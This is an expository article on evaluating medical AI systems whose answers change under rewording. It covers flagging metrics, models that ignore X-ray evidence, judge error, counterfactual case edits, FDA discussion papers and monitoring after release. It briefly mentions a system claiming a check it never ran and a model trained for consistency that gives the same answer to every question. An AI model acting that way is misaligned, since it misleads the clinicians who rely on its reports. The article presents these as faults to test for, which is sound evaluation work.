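Precision depends on the share of test questions with unstable answers. If only 5% of a hospital's questions had unstable answers, instead of 20%, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 28%, so nearly three in four flags would be false alarms. Researchers often choose hard questions on purpose, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so precision measured on such a set would be higher than on a ward.

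None of the three measures shows whether the answers are right. If 12 of the 144 stable, unflagged answers are wrong, recall, precision and the false alarm rate are exactly what they would be if all 144 were right. The tester has to compare the answers with the agreed ones. Suppose that this gives:

| | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Unstable, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
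| Stable, flagged | 16 | 3 |
| Stable, not flagged | 144 | 12 |

The system flagged 75% of the unstable questions but only 15 of the 31 wrong answers (48%). A question that the system handed over counts as wrong if its leading answer would have been wrong. The system answered 154 questions without a flag and got 16 of them wrong, a selective risk of 10.4%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If every flag leads to a handover with a loss of 0.5, and a wrong answer has a loss of 2, the system's total loss is 55 (16 × 2 + 46 × 0.5), compared with 62 for answering everything and 100 for handing everything over. If a wrong answer has a loss of 20 instead, the totals are 343, 620 and 100, and the hospital would do better without the system's answers.

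A correct flag can still come with an unhelpful response, so clinicians should compare each flagged response with the one they agreed in advance. For example, across 30 correct flags, the system might take the agreed action in 21 cases, hand over the question despite having safe advice available in 6, and only add "consult a professional" in 3. It would then have responded appropriately to 21 of the 40 unstable questions (53%), compared with a recall of 75%. The tester should also check any claim in the response against the saved record, so that the system doesn't get credit for a check it never ran. Repeating the run with other wordings can show whether the way the system handles unstable answers also depends on phrasing. For example, it might hedge when a nurse asks neutrally but answer confidently when a patient writes "right?"

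These measures can expose faults in a rule that sounds sensible. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a general-purpose system that abstains when this score exceeds 0.55:

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the agreement among three answers, $P$ is the overlap in meaning between the answers to the original and reworded questions, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words found in a supplied document. Without a document, $C$ is 0. If the three answers agree ($A = 1$) but the answer to the reworded question has an overlap of only 0.4, the score is 0.53 and the system still answers. A stability test could label that question unstable, but only testing the system's response would show that the user gets no warning.

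### Stability from ignoring the evidence

A model that ignores the X-ray can't be confused by how a question describes it. Besides blanking out the image, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried swapping in another patient's X-ray, and they ran both tests on a third model, CheXagent. The 2,499 questions asked whether a finding was present:

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's image |
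|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

They interpret this as a trade-off between stable answers and use of the image. The two MedGemma models fit that interpretation, but CheXagent changes its answers more often than MedGemma 4B and also seems to use the image less. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

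Even a model that reads every X-ray correctly will often give the same answer when the image is blanked or swapped. If a finding is absent from 70% of the X-rays and the model answers "no" to every blank image, blanking the X-ray would leave its answer unchanged 70% of the time. Swapping in a random patient's X-ray would change its answer only 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), because many pairs of patients have the same correct answer. A tester should calculate both figures for the actual mix of questions before deciding that a model ignores the image.

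Comparing accuracy with and without the image is more direct. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* did this for two systems that read pathology slides. Removing the slide, or showing the wrong one, did not detectably change the accuracy of SlideChat, which was also the most stable system under rewording. For written questions, controls that change a fact in the question serve the same purpose. They would also catch a model that has learned to give the same answer to every question, as one did when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained it for consistency alone.

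### Other ways a test can mislead

A few bad paraphrases can account for a large share of the flips. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 rewordings change the meaning and flip the answer half the time, while the other 920 flip it 5% of the time. The test finds 86 flips, 40 of them from the bad paraphrases. A clinician can find these with little work by reading every flipped pair. The clinician should also read a sample of the pairs that didn't flip, because if a rewording changed the question but the system gave the same answer, the test would count that error as stability.

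Errors by an automated judge can make a stable model appear to change its answers. Cocchieri and colleagues used one model to match free-text answers to the original options, and it agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 300 answers. If a judge mislabels 4.5% of yes-or-no answers at random, it will give two identical answers different labels 8.6% of the time (2 × 0.045 × 0.955). The study's second judge assessed answers that matched no option. A medical expert who reviewed 200 of its rulings found 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. Testers can estimate how much error a judge adds by having people label a sample of answer pairs, including pairs that the judge labelled as the same.

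Multiple-choice questions contain clues that real questions don't. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and showed only the four options, three leading models from 2025 still picked the correct one about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When models got credit only for choosing the right answer on every version, those scores fell to between 0.6% and 9.8%. Smaller models often did better with free text than with options, while larger ones did worse, so a ranking based on multiple-choice questions may not hold for a chatbot.

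The last common mistake is to count rewordings of one question as independent evidence. If a model misreads a case, it will probably get most versions of it wrong. With $n$ questions in $V$ wordings each, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nV}{1 + (V-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. For 200 questions in five wordings and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers are worth about 238. If accuracy is 80%, the margin of error is 5 percentage points and not the 2.5 that 1,000 independent answers would give.

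The simplest remedy is to calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings. The CoRA paper resampled the versions instead and reported a standard deviation of 0.001 for GPT-4o's score. That figure shows that the choice of versions mattered little, but it leaves out the chance variation in which questions were in the exam, which gives GPT-4o's plain accuracy a standard error of about 0.01.

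### Asking the model to change the facts

In the controls so far, the tester chooses which fact to change. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had the model choose. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions each and, for each question, named another answer option as the target. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, then answer the new case.

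One question asks for the first dose of heparin, an anticlotting drug, for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The answer is 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000. MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose and reaches the target. In a case of bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Valid changes |
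|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. In 57% of the failures the model's answer didn't move to the target, and in 26% the model changed too much of the case. This could matter for a system that has to say which fact would settle a question, because a model that can't find that fact will probably ask the patient for the wrong information.

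The scores may understate what the models can do, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and a small change may not be enough to make some targets correct. The scores may also overstate it, because "valid" required the model itself to choose the target as its answer and a judge to find the change plausible, but no clinician confirmed that the target had become correct. GPT-4o mini made most of the plausibility judgements, including some about its own cases.

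The same researchers added a sentence about race and sex to each case, and 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. They reported no comparison with harmless rewordings, so the result has the weakness that *Compared to What?* describes. Some of the edited cases also made no sense, such as one that begins with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman".

### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has started to ask about repeatability in these systems. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that an earlier draft guidance on AI devices refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes further, but it isn't guidance and sets no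 requirements. The comment period ended on October 19.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA lists ten things that a test could cover. Two of them together cover both halves of the test described here. One is robustness and reproducibility, which includes repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. The other is calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, where false confidence on contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.

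Other points in Innolitics' summary affect how a tester would score responses. The FDA would evaluate the final product as users see it, so a flip rate for the underlying model wouldn't be enough. Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as harm. An instruction with "talk to your doctor" added is still an instruction, so a developer couldn't lower a product's risk with a generic hedge. A language model may act as a judge if it is independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer.

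### Monitoring after release

A test describes one version of a system, and the model's supplier may replace that version without the hospital doing anything. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect such changes. For changes in general, the options under consideration range from the manufacturer's own records to FDA authorisation in advance. Purkayastha and colleagues recommend repeating their tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the search system or the sampling settings. A reasonable schedule for a hospital would be:

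| What happened | What to run |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt, document source or sampling setting | The whole test |
| A new specialty, language or group of users | New questions and wordings from that group |
| The share of live questions that the system flags rises or falls sharply | Clinician review of recent cases, then the whole test |
| No known change | A small fixed set of questions, on a schedule |

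The fixed set is meant to catch unannounced changes to the system. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, has proposed running one every night. Flip rates vary by chance, so the hospital should first run the set many times on an unchanged system and use the results to set the alarm level. Even if chance triggers the alarm on only one night in a hundred, there will be three or four false alarms a year.

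According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA's paper describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the tests, watching for drift in performance, and having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. The FDA is also considering whether more monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a study before release covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. But monitoring may find an error only after a patient has acted on it.

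Of the three, only clinician review can find new errors among stable answers, and only if the sample includes unflagged answers. In the invented test, 16 of the 154 unflagged answers were wrong, 12 of them on questions where the answer never changed. A clinician who read 30 randomly chosen unflagged answers would have at least a 96% chance of seeing one or more wrong answers.
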